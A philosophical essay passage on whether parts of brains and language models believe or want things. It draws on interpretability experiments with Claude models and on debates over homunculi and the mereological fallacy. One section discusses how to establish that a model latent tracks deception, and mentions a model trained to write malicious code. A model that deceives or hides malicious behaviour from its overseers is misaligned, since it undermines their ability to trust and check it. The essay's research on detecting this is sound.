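The strongest recent evidence for components with everyday labels comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied several Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the method calculates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance of producing that token, immediately or later in the text. Averaging the results over 1,000 prompts gives a direction for each token. Patterns made from a small number of these directions form the J-space.

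This method starts from a word, so every direction it finds already has a name. The evidence for transparency therefore comes from experiments that swap one word's direction for another's, rather than from the names alone.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time. The spider direction thus does much of what we would expect from an everyday description such as "it has worked out that the animal is a spider".

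But these directions account for only a small part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's overall activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. In a task where the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so on 5%. Most latents outside the J-space concerned syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

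In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Everyday psychology would explain all these abilities in a person by a single state, knowing that the passage is in Spanish. In the model, the stated answer depends on a different component from the continuation, as Clark's fragmentation argument predicts.

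Words for emotions appear as well. In tests of how models behave under pressure, the lens showed "panic" even when the output did not mention it, and training a model as an assistant made "empathy" appear while it read a user's message. This is only limited evidence that these directions play the everyday role of emotions, because a panic direction might represent panic as a topic, just as the spider direction represents spiders. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, descriptions of experience became flat and mechanical, whether the model was describing itself or a person who had just opened a letter from an old friend. This suggests that the components involved are not specific to the model's own states. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

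Outside checks are still limited. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the work changed partly in response to their questions while it was in progress. But Shi and colleagues knew of no replication as of September 2026, and the models are proprietary.

### Exact descriptions without everyday ones

Some mechanisms have a complete mathematical description that matches nothing in everyday psychology. A clock face is a simple example. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because hours start again after twelve. A network can do this kind of addition by treating each number as an angle, with 30 degrees for each hour, and using the formulas

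cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 5 and 9, the angles *A* and *B* are 150 and 270 degrees. The first formula gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network can score each possible hour by the cosine of the difference between the hour's angle and 60 degrees. Two o'clock scores 1, but one and three o'clock score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. A second set of waves, with 150 degrees for each hour, also scores two o'clock at 1 but scores its neighbours at −0.87. If the network adds the two scores, the correct hour gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

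In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this kind of wrap-around addition had learned a method based on these formulas. Someone who knows the method can state exactly what a component contributes, such as cos *A* cos *B*. The mechanism is still semantically opaque, because no everyday phrase describes that contribution, and a person who adds five hours to nine o'clock is not aware of multiplying cosines.

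Shi and colleagues describe work by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which language models also arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. A circle does not prove that a model calculates with angles. GPT-2 has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. In two larger models, transplanting only the circular part of a layer's activity from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transplanting all of the layer's activity. This shows that the circle carries the relevant information, but not how the model uses it.

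Both kinds of finding can occur in one model. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, much as a person might work it out. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place without any number appearing in the lens. Swapping the directions that represent numbers did not affect where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a number did appear, and swapping it changed the answer. Related work found that a model tracks line length as a position along a curve in activation space. So "it is counting the characters" describes the model's behaviour in both line-length tasks, but the lens finds a matching component only when the model is asked for the length.

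### What would justify the label "deception"?

A latent called "deception" might respond to stories about con artists, to false statements or to the model's own attempts to mislead someone. Only the last would match what people mean by saying the model is deceiving them. Shi and colleagues distinguish several levels of claim about a feature, from the claim that it can be decoded to the claim that it has a causal role that predicts new results. The main kinds of evidence would support the following conclusions about the "deception" label.

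| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is most active on passages about lying | It responds to some examples of the topic | Whether it is also active on unrelated passages or silent on other lies |
| A decoder can use it to tell deceptive answers from honest ones | It carries information about deception | Whether the model uses that information |
| Raising it makes the model's answers deceptive | It can affect behaviour in the expected way | Whether it does so when nobody interferes |
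| Lowering it stops the model from deceiving but leaves honest mistakes and fiction unchanged | It contributes specifically to the deception tested | Whether it contributes to other kinds of deception |

Templeton and colleagues' work provides evidence of the first and third kinds for selected latents. This evidence supports the claim that some latents are related to deception as a topic and can influence what the model writes. It does not show that any of them is active whenever the model deceives, or that any is inactive when the model merely describes a liar.

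Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-space of a model that had been trained to write malicious code. These words help someone checking the model for hidden faults decide where to look. But the same words could appear if the model were recognising a trick in code it was reading.

Even the result in the last row of the table would not make the latent a complete match for deception. Deceiving someone means, roughly, trying to make them believe something one thinks is false. He and colleagues therefore ask how a model represents what is true and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to determine its output. A latent could reverse true answers, and pass all four tests on simple questions, without representing the facts or the listener. The model as a whole might then be deceptive, but the latent's role would be closer to "give the opposite answer".

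## What belief and desire require, and what a part lacks

A latent that only reversed true answers could cause a language model to lie about simple questions, yet it would be odd to call the latent a liar. More experiments on the latent would not make this less odd. When people say that someone believes, wants or intends something, they can normally draw many conclusions about that person, but hardly any of those conclusions follow when they say the same of a part.

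### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities", which philosophers now call the personal level, from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system" (quoted in Hornsby, *Personal and sub personal*, 2000).

Dennett's example was pain. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away because it hurts. She can say where it hurts, but if someone asks how she knows that it is a pain and not an itch, she can only answer that she just does. For Dennett, explanation at the personal level ends there. Any further explanation has to describe the signals that travel from her skin to her spinal cord and brain, and those that move her arm. Dennett thought it a mistake to look for the pain among these signals.

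Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, uses a broken window to distinguish two kinds of explanation. We can explain why the window broke by an earlier event, such as someone throwing a stone, and we can explain how glass shatters by its molecular structure. Everyday psychology gives the first kind of explanation, tracing an action to the beliefs, desires and feelings that came before it. Subpersonal explanations are of the second kind, because they explain what a person can do by what her parts do.

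Drayson warns that later writers turned this distinction between explanations into one between kinds of state. Uriah Kriegel, for example, calls the visual representations that guide quick movements subpersonal and those in another pathway potentially personal. In Dennett's sense, a theory that mentions either kind of representation is subpersonal, because it explains the person's abilities by her parts. The two levels of explanation can also be about the same state. If Fodor is right, a belief is a relation to a sentence in an inner code, so "she believed it" and the computational account refer to the same state.

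Labelling a brain state "subpersonal" therefore leaves open whether it is a belief, which depends on what else must be true of someone who believes something.

### What follows from a belief

Suppose a woman sees that a cup on the kitchen table is full. If we say that she believes this, we expect her to be able to reason from it. She may conclude that the cup will spill on the stairs if she also believes that full cups do, or that her brother is ill if she believes that he leaves his coffee only when he is ill. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He does not claim that people draw every conclusion available to them, or that they draw only valid ones.

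She can also use the concepts in her belief to think other things. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this requirement on thought the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* describes it, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of things and properties. If the woman can think that the cup is full and that the jug is cracked, she can also think that the cup is cracked and that the jug is full. With concepts for 20 objects and 30 properties, she could think 600 thoughts of this kind.

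The generality constraint resembles the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in people and animals. However, they offered systematicity as a fact for psychologists to explain, while the constraint is a claim about what any thinker must be able to do. Philosophers disagree about how strong it should be. *The generality of particular thought* defends only a weaker version, and Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, note that philosophers have used the constraint for different purposes. Even a weak version would require the woman to be able to think some other things about the cup, and to think of some other things as full.

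Her belief can lead to different actions, depending on what she wants. She might drink from the cup, carry it slowly to protect the carpet, or throw the coffee over a burning tea towel. Likewise, someone who knows what she wants can predict different actions as her beliefs change. If she wants coffee and finds the cup empty, she will probably try the pot, and if that is empty too, she may go out to a café. Bennett relied on a similar variety of actions when he accepted that an animal wants food but denied that a thermostat wants warmth.

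Her belief can also be reasonable or unreasonable. If she watched her brother drain the cup and still believes it is full, her belief is unreasonable. Smithies (2019), in a blog post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that such standards apply to beliefs but not to the hidden states that help produce them. Rationality requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not with the rules her brain uses to analyse sentences.

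### States that inform beliefs without being beliefs

Stich named these hidden states subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief. They help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. For example, people can quickly tell whether a new sentence in their language is grammatical, but usually cannot say how. Presumably their brains store information about the language's grammar.

Stich compares an ordinary speaker, whose language system stores a certain rule, with a linguist who has come to believe that rule. In his example, both also believe that if the rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, because the stored rule does not combine with her belief about Chomsky. Stich suspects that speakers do not store rules in this form, but he assumes they do to keep the comparison simple.

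The isolation can also work in the other direction. In experiments by the psychologist Julesz, people looked at two identical random patterns of black and white dots, one with each eye, and saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in the visual system must register the shift, but nobody can report that state. A person could come to *believe* that the dots fell on different parts of her two retinas if a scientist she trusted told her so or she read it off an instrument. But Stich thinks she probably couldn't reach the corresponding visual state by inference from that or any other belief.

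Experiments by another psychologist, Hess, are a less clear case. Men looked at two photographs of a young woman that differed only in the size of her pupils. They found her more attractive in the one with larger pupils, but generally could not identify any difference between the two. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the information was not completely inaccessible. Stich suggests that the question would have given them a new belief rather than revealed one they already had. Without being asked, a man who believed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph would have been unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger.

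Stich treats conscious access and integration with other beliefs as the two marks of belief. He suspects that they go together for a reason, but does not know what it is. Smithies thinks that access is the one that matters. He imagines someone who would not judge a stored rule to be correct if she considered it. The rule still combines with her beliefs and leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds her conclusion irrational and infers that the rule is not a belief. A defender of Stich could reply that it is an unconscious belief, and that her only fault is failing to recognise it. This dispute makes little difference to states early in visual processing, which lack both marks.

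Gilbert Harman's view would remove the boundary. He held that people infer where objects are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that these inferences start from the stimulation of the retina. Since perceivers use the stimulations as they use beliefs in inference, he thought there was some reason to call the stimulations beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may start there but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also asks what such a belief would be about. Harman accepted that most people have no beliefs about their retinas, and suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich takes this as an admission that these states differ from ordinary beliefs. If we called them beliefs anyway, we would need a new word for the states that people can report and freely reason with.

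### From a full cup to a single cell

The woman can reason from her belief about the cup, use its concepts in new thoughts, act on it for many purposes, and hold it reasonably or unreasonably. These abilities disappear at different levels between the whole woman and a single cell, which has none of them.

Suppose that activity in one visual area varies with the height of the coffee in the cup. This is a simplification, because the brain divides up the processing of even simple scenes. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, explain that when someone sees a red object moving, separate visual pathways mainly process its colour and its motion before a later representation combines them.

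The area could register other heights in other parts of the scene, so it meets the generality constraint to a small extent. But it could not combine a height with "yesterday", "not" or "my brother's". Its activity has much the same effects on a few other areas whatever the woman believes about stairs. The activity helps her drink or pour, but which she does depends on the rest of her brain. It can also be inaccurate, for example if a dark stain inside the cup looks like the surface of the coffee. If the area still responded the same way when she knew about the stain, nobody would call it unreasonable.

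The same area may depend on information that the woman herself lacks. Dennett points out that some levels of visual processing must use information that people cannot consciously access, about rapid eye movements and changes in the inner ear.

One of the cells involved might be an edge cell like those Hubel and Wiesel recorded. It fires when the line between coffee and china crosses its receptive field at a certain angle, and it would fire the same way for the edge of a tray. Someone who knew that the cell was firing and what the woman wanted still could not predict what she would do. The cell also isn't making an unreasonable mistake about the cup when it responds to the tray.

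A complete system, such as the network that sorts objects into mines and rocks, can lack the same abilities. Clark considers this network "too impoverished" to have real beliefs. It cannot use its "mine" signal to represent that the mine is rusty or that yesterday's rock was a mine after all, or to conclude that a ship should turn back. An operator could use the signal to avoid mines or to collect them, but those would be the operator's goals. The network can misclassify a rock, but it has no other beliefs that should have led it to a different answer.

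| | Reasons with other beliefs | Forms new combinations | Serves many goals | Can be unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who sees the full cup | Yes, with almost any | Yes, with her other concepts | Yes, her own | Yes |
| Visual area | No | Only of heights and places | Only through the rest of her brain | No, only inaccurate |
| Mine and rock network | No | No | Only through its operator | No, only inaccurate |
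| Edge cell | No | No | Only through the rest of her brain | No |

Clark also imagines a machine with many networks and input channels, which speaks, moves and recognizes things in such varied ways that we would want to say it knows about mines. If an engineer installed the mine and rock network unchanged in that machine, the machine might believe that there was a mine ahead, while the network did exactly what it had done before. Whether "believes" applies depends on abilities that the network itself lacks, both inside the machine and outside it.

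In the last row, "the cell believes that there is an edge" can mean only that the cell responds to something and affects something else, which is also true of a doorbell. One can accept that the statement makes sense and still find that it adds nothing to a description of what the cell responds to and affects. Some philosophers hold that such statements make no sense, because they commit the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

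### What a receiver of signals needs

Neuroscientists often say that neurons send one another messages, which might seem to imply that the receiving cell learns something. In *A teleosemantic approach to information in the brain* (2012), Rosa Cao sets two requirements for a genuine receiver of meaningful signals. It must be competent, meaning it can use the signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and flexible, meaning the signal alone does not fix its response.

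The woman meets both requirements when someone calls from the kitchen that the coffee is ready. She can fetch a cup, offer it to a guest or let it go cold, and her choice can get her something she wants. A spike raises or lowers a neuron's activity, and the neuron fires or does not, but it obtains nothing comparable to the coffee.

Cao considers several possible signals, including single spikes, the chemicals that neurons release and spikes across many cells, and possible receivers ranging from single cells to groups of them. Hutto and Myin quote her main conclusions in *Evolving Enactivism*. She allows that a neuron could count as a receiver because of how the receiving side of a synapse works, but its world would be "claustrophobically small", and it would represent something like "I'm active! I'm active!" She compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules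 for answering Chinese messages without understanding them. The cell responds to regularities and rewards in its immediate surroundings, which evolution has coordinated with what matters to the animal. Areas of the brain may handle minimally meaningful information, but for Cao only whole organisms clearly combine competence with flexibility.

Learning changes a neuron's synapses and therefore how it responds later, but this does not by itself let the neuron use a current signal in different ways for different ends. In a later paper, *Signaling in the Brain*, Cao asks whether synapses or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are better candidates than whole neurons for the brain's functional units. Synapses fit the signalling picture better in some respects, but a smaller unit is unlikely to have a wider range of responses.

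Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, gives another reason to doubt that neurons want or believe anything. He draws on a view from recent work on communication that a signal has meaning only if some interest justifies the response to it. Even bacteria can meet this condition. Some release a molecule when enough of their own kind are nearby, and their neighbours respond by forming a film, which may keep the colony attached to a surface with a steady supply of nutrients. This benefits the bacteria in the evolutionary sense. Most neurons, however, do not divide, so they leave no descendants for natural selection to favour. Rathkopf thinks neurons have interests, if at all, only in a very weak and controversial sense. On this account, there is more reason to say that a bacterium wants nutrients than that one of the woman's edge cells wants an edge.

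His other reason builds on Cao's work. Most single neurons contribute only a little to any action, so their firing does not reliably cause behaviour that would help someone interpret it. There may be exceptions. If one cell's firing always made a fish dart away, we could more plausibly say it signalled danger. But that cell still could not combine danger with anything else the fish had registered, or produce a different action when the fish was hungry.

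Hutto and Myin go further than Cao and deny that any neural activity has content. Their conclusion depends on a wider dispute about theories of content, but the gap between a neuron and a believer exists however that dispute is resolved. Rathkopf lists measurements of how much information sensory neurons transmit about a stimulus, including 133 bits per second for a neuron in a frog's auditory system and 294 for one in a cricket. These figures give a precise measure of a neuron's response to a stimulus, but a higher figure does not mean that the neuron is closer to having beliefs.

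### Whether "believes" only becomes vague

A critic could accept all these differences and say that they only make "believes" vague when we apply it to parts. "Bald" still has a meaning even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Perhaps, the critic might say, a cell believes things to a very small degree. Stich's own account of representation seems to support the critic. On that account, a state represents that the cup is full if it resembles the belief that the cup is full in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes or in what people can infer from it. The resemblance can be strong or weak, and how much is enough depends on what the description is for.

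Ordinary believers also fall short of the ideal. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the usual standards for belief are met only imperfectly, both by the states people express in words and by those that show only in their other behaviour. Someone may sincerely say that a glass bridge is safe and still be unable to step onto it. If belief required perfect integration, perhaps nobody would believe anything. Infants, many animals and some machines may be borderline cases, with some of the relevant abilities but not others.

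A word can have borderline cases and still clearly fail to apply to something. No exact moment separates day from night, but midnight is clearly not day. Dennett's intentional stance, a method of prediction, suggests a way to tell whether a use of "believes" has any content. As Rathkopf explains it, we treat an organism as a rational agent and ascribe to it whatever mental contents would make sense given its goals and surroundings. The ascription is justified to the extent that it makes our predictions more accurate or easier to reach.

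Once we know which patterns of light make the edge cell fire and what its firing does to other cells, "it believes that there is an edge" gives us no new predictions and no quicker way to make the old ones. A complete description of every neuron in the woman's brain might in principle predict her behaviour too. But "she believes that the cup is full" lets us predict, from very little information, what she will do if she learns that the coffee is poisoned, that her guest has left or that a tea towel is on fire. The neuron-by-neuron description would be far longer, and it would hide what these cases have in common.

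The visual area is an intermediate case. "It takes the cup to be full" could usefully summarise its responses to many different images. But "its activity varies with the height of the coffee" would summarise them just as well, without suggesting that the area could draw conclusions about the stairs.

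## Whether parts can be described as simpler agents

Even if a single cell believes nothing, scientists may find it useful to describe larger parts of a brain as simple agents that search, compare and remember. Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan made this a general method for explaining a mind, known as homuncular functionalism. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object that psychological words make no sense when applied to parts, even in a weakened sense. The philosopher Carrie Figdor has the opposite objection, that the words need no weakening and may be literally true of parts.

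### Explaining a mind without a little man

If we explain how a woman recognises her brother by saying that a homunculus (Latin for "little man") looks at images in her brain, we must then explain how the little man recognises the brother. Explaining that in the same way would require another little man inside him, and so on without end. Anthony Kenny named this mistake the homunculus fallacy in 1971. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, notes that Descartes warned against imagining a second pair of eyes inside the brain, although he also suggested that the soul could look at the pictures there.

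Fodor made fun of a similar explanation of how people tie their shoes, in which a little man in the head follows a rulebook. But he did not conclude that inner agents are always useless. As Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, sets out the view, an explanation may include them on three conditions:

1. No agent has the same ability that the explanation is supposed to explain.
2. Each agent's ability is simpler than that ability.
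3. The explanation keeps dividing the agents until only operations that need no intelligence remain.

Lycan describes a team of agents who are each "more specialized and less talented" than the person they together form. Fodor treats an agent as a temporary stand-in for a set of instructions that mentions no unexplained psychological process.

A hypothetical system for recognising people a woman knows can be divided into four agents. The whole system receives a photograph and reports "That's her brother". Within it, a finder locates the face, a measurer reduces it to a few lengths expressed as fractions of its width, a clerk fetches the same proportions for people the woman knows, and a judge picks the closest match.

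| | Distance between eyes | Length of nose | Width of mouth | Sum of squared differences from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 | |
| Brother | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.0005 |
| Neighbour | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.0061 |

The judge names the person with the smallest sum, if that sum is below 0.002. It comes closest of the four parts to recognising the brother, but it handles only lists of numbers and would work just as well on the proportions of chairs. The next step is to divide the judge into parts that subtract, multiply, add and compare two numbers. Each consists of switches that open or close depending on the voltage they receive, which requires no intelligence. Dennett would say that the explanation has discharged this homunculus. The other three need the same treatment, and the finder would be much harder to discharge because faces vary in size,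 angle and lighting.

If a brain worked this way, its larger parts would be fairly transparent, since anyone can understand a description like "finds the face". But an engineer's division of labour may not be the one that evolved, and Clark's fragmentation argument gives a reason to doubt that it is. Dennett later revised his account. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that the revision reveals a tension between describing a system by its beliefs and goals and describing it by its design. They think this tension may even cast doubt on whether cognitive neuroscience, as researchers now practise it, can reliably discover the mechanisms of the mind.

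### The mereological fallacy

If the finder and the judge were parts of a brain, Bennett and Hacker would object to saying that they find or judge anything. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) compares it to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. It is the aeroplane that flies, by wholly mechanical means, so their objection does not require minds to be non-mechanical. They also allow that some psychological words apply to parts of the body, as when a leg hurts or a head itches.

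Their main argument concerns criteria, meaning the kinds of behaviour that justify applying a word and help to give it its meaning:

1. Part of what "believes" means is that certain behaviour justifies saying that someone believes something.
2. So the word makes sense only when applied to something that could behave in such ways.
3. Brains and their parts cannot behave in any of these ways.
4. So "this part of the brain believes that the cat is under the sofa" is neither true nor false, but senseless.

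A small girl who sees a cat run under a sofa may toddle over, look underneath and seem puzzled if the cat has gone. Her prefrontal cortex cannot do any of this. Bennett and Hacker claim that for her to believe the cat is under the sofa, it must make sense to describe her as doing such things. They do not claim that she must actually do them, or that her belief consists in doing them.

The second edition of Bennett and Hacker's *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2022) has a chapter on the mereological fallacy. In a foreword, the physiologist Denis Noble writes that it makes no sense to give the heart's molecules the function of pumping blood around the body. But one could equally say that "this molecule pumps blood around the body" is false, because we know what pumping is and can see that a molecule does not do it. "This cell believes that there is a cat" may be false for a similar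 reason, in which case Bennett and Hacker would be right to reject it but wrong to call it senseless.

Dennett defends the scientists in a reply that Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* quotes. He agrees that it would be a mistake to attribute a full belief to a part of the brain. He says scientists attribute only a diminished sort of belief, without many of the everyday implications, such as responsibility and comprehension. He compares this to the way a young child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor. He also points out that engineers explain household gadgets in the same terms, and that this way of speaking has helped researchers form and test hypotheses.

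Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can answer "Where is the doctor?" by pointing to her father's office, and no part of a brain can do anything like that. They ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They think a brain is no more like a believer than it is like an ocean, though brains and oceans are both grey, wrinkled and full of currents.

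Unlike the comparison in the ocean joke, a diminished description can guide research. An engineer who learns that the face system contains a judge knows to look for a circuit that compares stored measurements with new ones, but nobody can learn how a brain works from its wrinkles. Bennett and Hacker have a better case against treating such a description as the explanation itself. "The judge sort of recognises him" does not explain how the system picks the brother over the neighbour, whereas the subtractions and the limit of 0.002 do. This is expected on Fodor's account, because the judge was only standing in for those instructions. The diminished word is useful mainly until the explanation is complete.

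Balderas Rosas lists four ways to avoid the fallacy, all of which Bennett and Hacker themselves accept. A scientist can use a psychological word in a derived sense, by analogy, as a separate word that happens to look the same, or as a metaphor. For example, a neuroscientist who defines "remembers" as "stays active after the stimulus has gone" can apply it to cells without committing the fallacy, unless she then concludes that the cells could be nostalgic.

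Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, are a harder case for Bennett and Hacker. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere did not know what the other could see. Bennett and Hacker answer that this only redescribes the behaviour, which is partly explained by the cut fibres and the hemispheres' different functions. But each hemisphere largely controls one hand. If the left hand picks out an object that only the right hemisphere has received signals about, this looks much more like behaviour that could justify the word "knows" than anything a single cell does. Bennett and Hacker would insist that the patient picked out the object, using her left hand. Even so, their third premise is less secure for a hemisphere than for an edge cell.

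### Searle's objections

The philosopher John Searle also rejects the charge of a mereological fallacy, but his reasons do not help Dennett. According to Bennett and Hacker, Searle holds that consciousness is a property of the brain and exists independently of behaviour. On his view, behaviour is only evidence for consciousness, so an argument from criteria would confuse the evidence for pain with the pain itself. Bennett and Hacker reply that they draw the same distinction. They accept that an animal can be in pain without showing it, but they think we can say this only of something that could show it.

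Searle also argues that the brain is part of the person's body, not of the person, so someone who says that the brain thinks is not confusing a part with its whole. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises a similar doubt and restates the objection in terms of family resemblances between uses of a word. Bennett and Hacker answer that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. They accept that "part of the person" sounds odd, and suggest that this is because we use "person" mainly in moral or legal contexts.

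In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries identifies another disagreement, about what neuroscience should provide. Bennett and Hacker describe vision research as a search for the neural structures an animal needs to see. Searle demands that neuroscience go further and identify conditions in the brain that are sufficient to cause consciousness.

Even if Searle is entirely right, only the brain as a whole would be conscious. It would not follow that a part of the brain sort of judges faces, and Searle argues against homuncular functionalism.

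### Giving a part the same ability as the whole

Dennett, Bennett and Hacker agree that parts of a brain do not have full beliefs. Figdor thinks they should not rule out such beliefs in advance. Homuncular functionalists forbid attributing to a part the ability they want to explain, because they expect the explanation to be circular. Figdor replies that scientists often attribute the same ability to a whole and its parts without circularity. Her example, taken from Elliott Sober, is that planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate.

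The physics of that example is doubtful, since the spins of a planet's nuclei point in practically every direction and contribute almost nothing to its rotation. But simpler cases support her. A train's carriages leave the station because its locomotive moves, and this is a good explanation even though someone still has to explain how a locomotive moves. Following Sober, Figdor separates the question of why a particular thing rotates from the question of what rotation is. Rotating parts may help to answer only the first question.

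An explanation can repeat an ability, against the first of the three conditions, as long as the repetition eventually stops. For example, an office manager can sort eight cards by giving four each to two assistants, then combining their sorted piles by repeatedly taking the lower of the two top cards. Each assistant does the same with two juniors, who get two cards each and only have to compare them. The manager and the assistants all sort cards in exactly the same sense of "sort", but the explanation still works because the piles get smaller and the process ends with a comparison of two cards.

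Figdor would also drop the requirement that an explanation eventually stop attributing psychological abilities to parts. She argues that an explanation that still attributes such abilities to parts may be incomplete but not empty. This is true of any single step, but an explanation that attributed the same ability to every part at every level would never be complete, and the regress that worried Kenny would return.

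Figdor also appeals to how scientists describe neural systems. In a 1981 model of learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described adaptive systems as predicting and anticipating, and suggested that groups of neurons might be among these systems. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate patterns of neural activity. Figdor says that if homuncular functionalists answer that neurons do not *really* predict, they can dismiss any evidence in the same way, which makes their theory impossible to refute.

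In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor defends a view she calls Literalism, which is mainly a claim about what scientists mean. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a Literalist holds that "predict" refers to the same kind of activity in a child, a dog, a pea plant and a neuron, even if neurons turn out not to predict. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor adds that we learn about minds from the human case, but that this does not make humans the standard for ascribing psychological abilities correctly.

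Something else must then provide the standard. We know rotation from everyday experience of spinning tops and ballerinas, but we also have equations that distinguish it from other motions, whatever is moving. Figdor proposes that mathematical models can provide a similar standard for psychological words. Her main example is a model of simple decisions.

### The drift-diffusion model

In a typical experiment, a person sees a blurred picture and presses one key for a face and another for a house. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes her decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. In a simple version, the evidence *x* starts at 0 and changes according to

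d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and it is lower when the picture is more blurred. The term d*W* is random noise, and *s* sets its strength. In each short interval Δ*t*, *x* changes by *v*Δ*t* plus a random amount, typically about *s*√Δ*t* in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The person gives the correct answer if *x* reaches a threshold *a* first, and the wrong answer if it reaches −*a* first.

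The model's predictions for accuracy and average decision time follow from the equation:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table sets *s* to 1 and leaves out the time needed to see the picture and press the key.

| Situation | Drift *v* | Threshold *a* | Correct answers | Average decision time |
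|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, told to hurry | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| Clear picture, no special instruction | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Clear picture, told to be careful | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 seconds |
| Blurred picture, no special instruction | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

The first three rows show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, but it gives the noise more time to cancel out. A blurred picture makes answers both slower and less accurate.

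In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies, in an experiment that Drayson (2020) describes in *Why I am not a Literalist*. They trained flies to choose between two concentrations of an odour, then varied the difference between the concentrations. When the concentrations were closer together, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in FoxP, a gene linked to speech and movement disorders in humans, needed more time than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. The simple version above can produce this pattern if the drift halves and the threshold doubles. Accuracy then stays at 88%, but the average decision takes four times as long.

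Figdor stresses that nobody could know in advance whether the model would fit flies. Experiments showed that it did, and that result did not depend on whether flies seem to us to make decisions.

### Whether anything that fits the equation decides

A pollen grain in a narrow channel of slowly flowing water obeys the same equation. The current provides the drift, and collisions with water molecules provide the noise. Suppose the channel has a drain at each end, equally far from where the grain starts. A faster current makes the grain more likely to leave by the downstream drain, and to leave sooner. Moving both drains further away also makes it more likely to leave downstream, but it takes longer. Although the grain makes no decisions, it shows the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as the person at the keyboard, if leaving downstream counts as correct.

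Drayson reports that if the model fitted a body of water, Figdor would count this as relevant evidence that the water makes decisions, but would accept that scientists could have legitimate reasons to deny it. Figdor also concedes that a model's success in a new area does not imply that the words used to interpret it keep their meaning. Given these concessions, a good fit cannot settle whether something decides, so scientists also need other evidence about flies and neurons.

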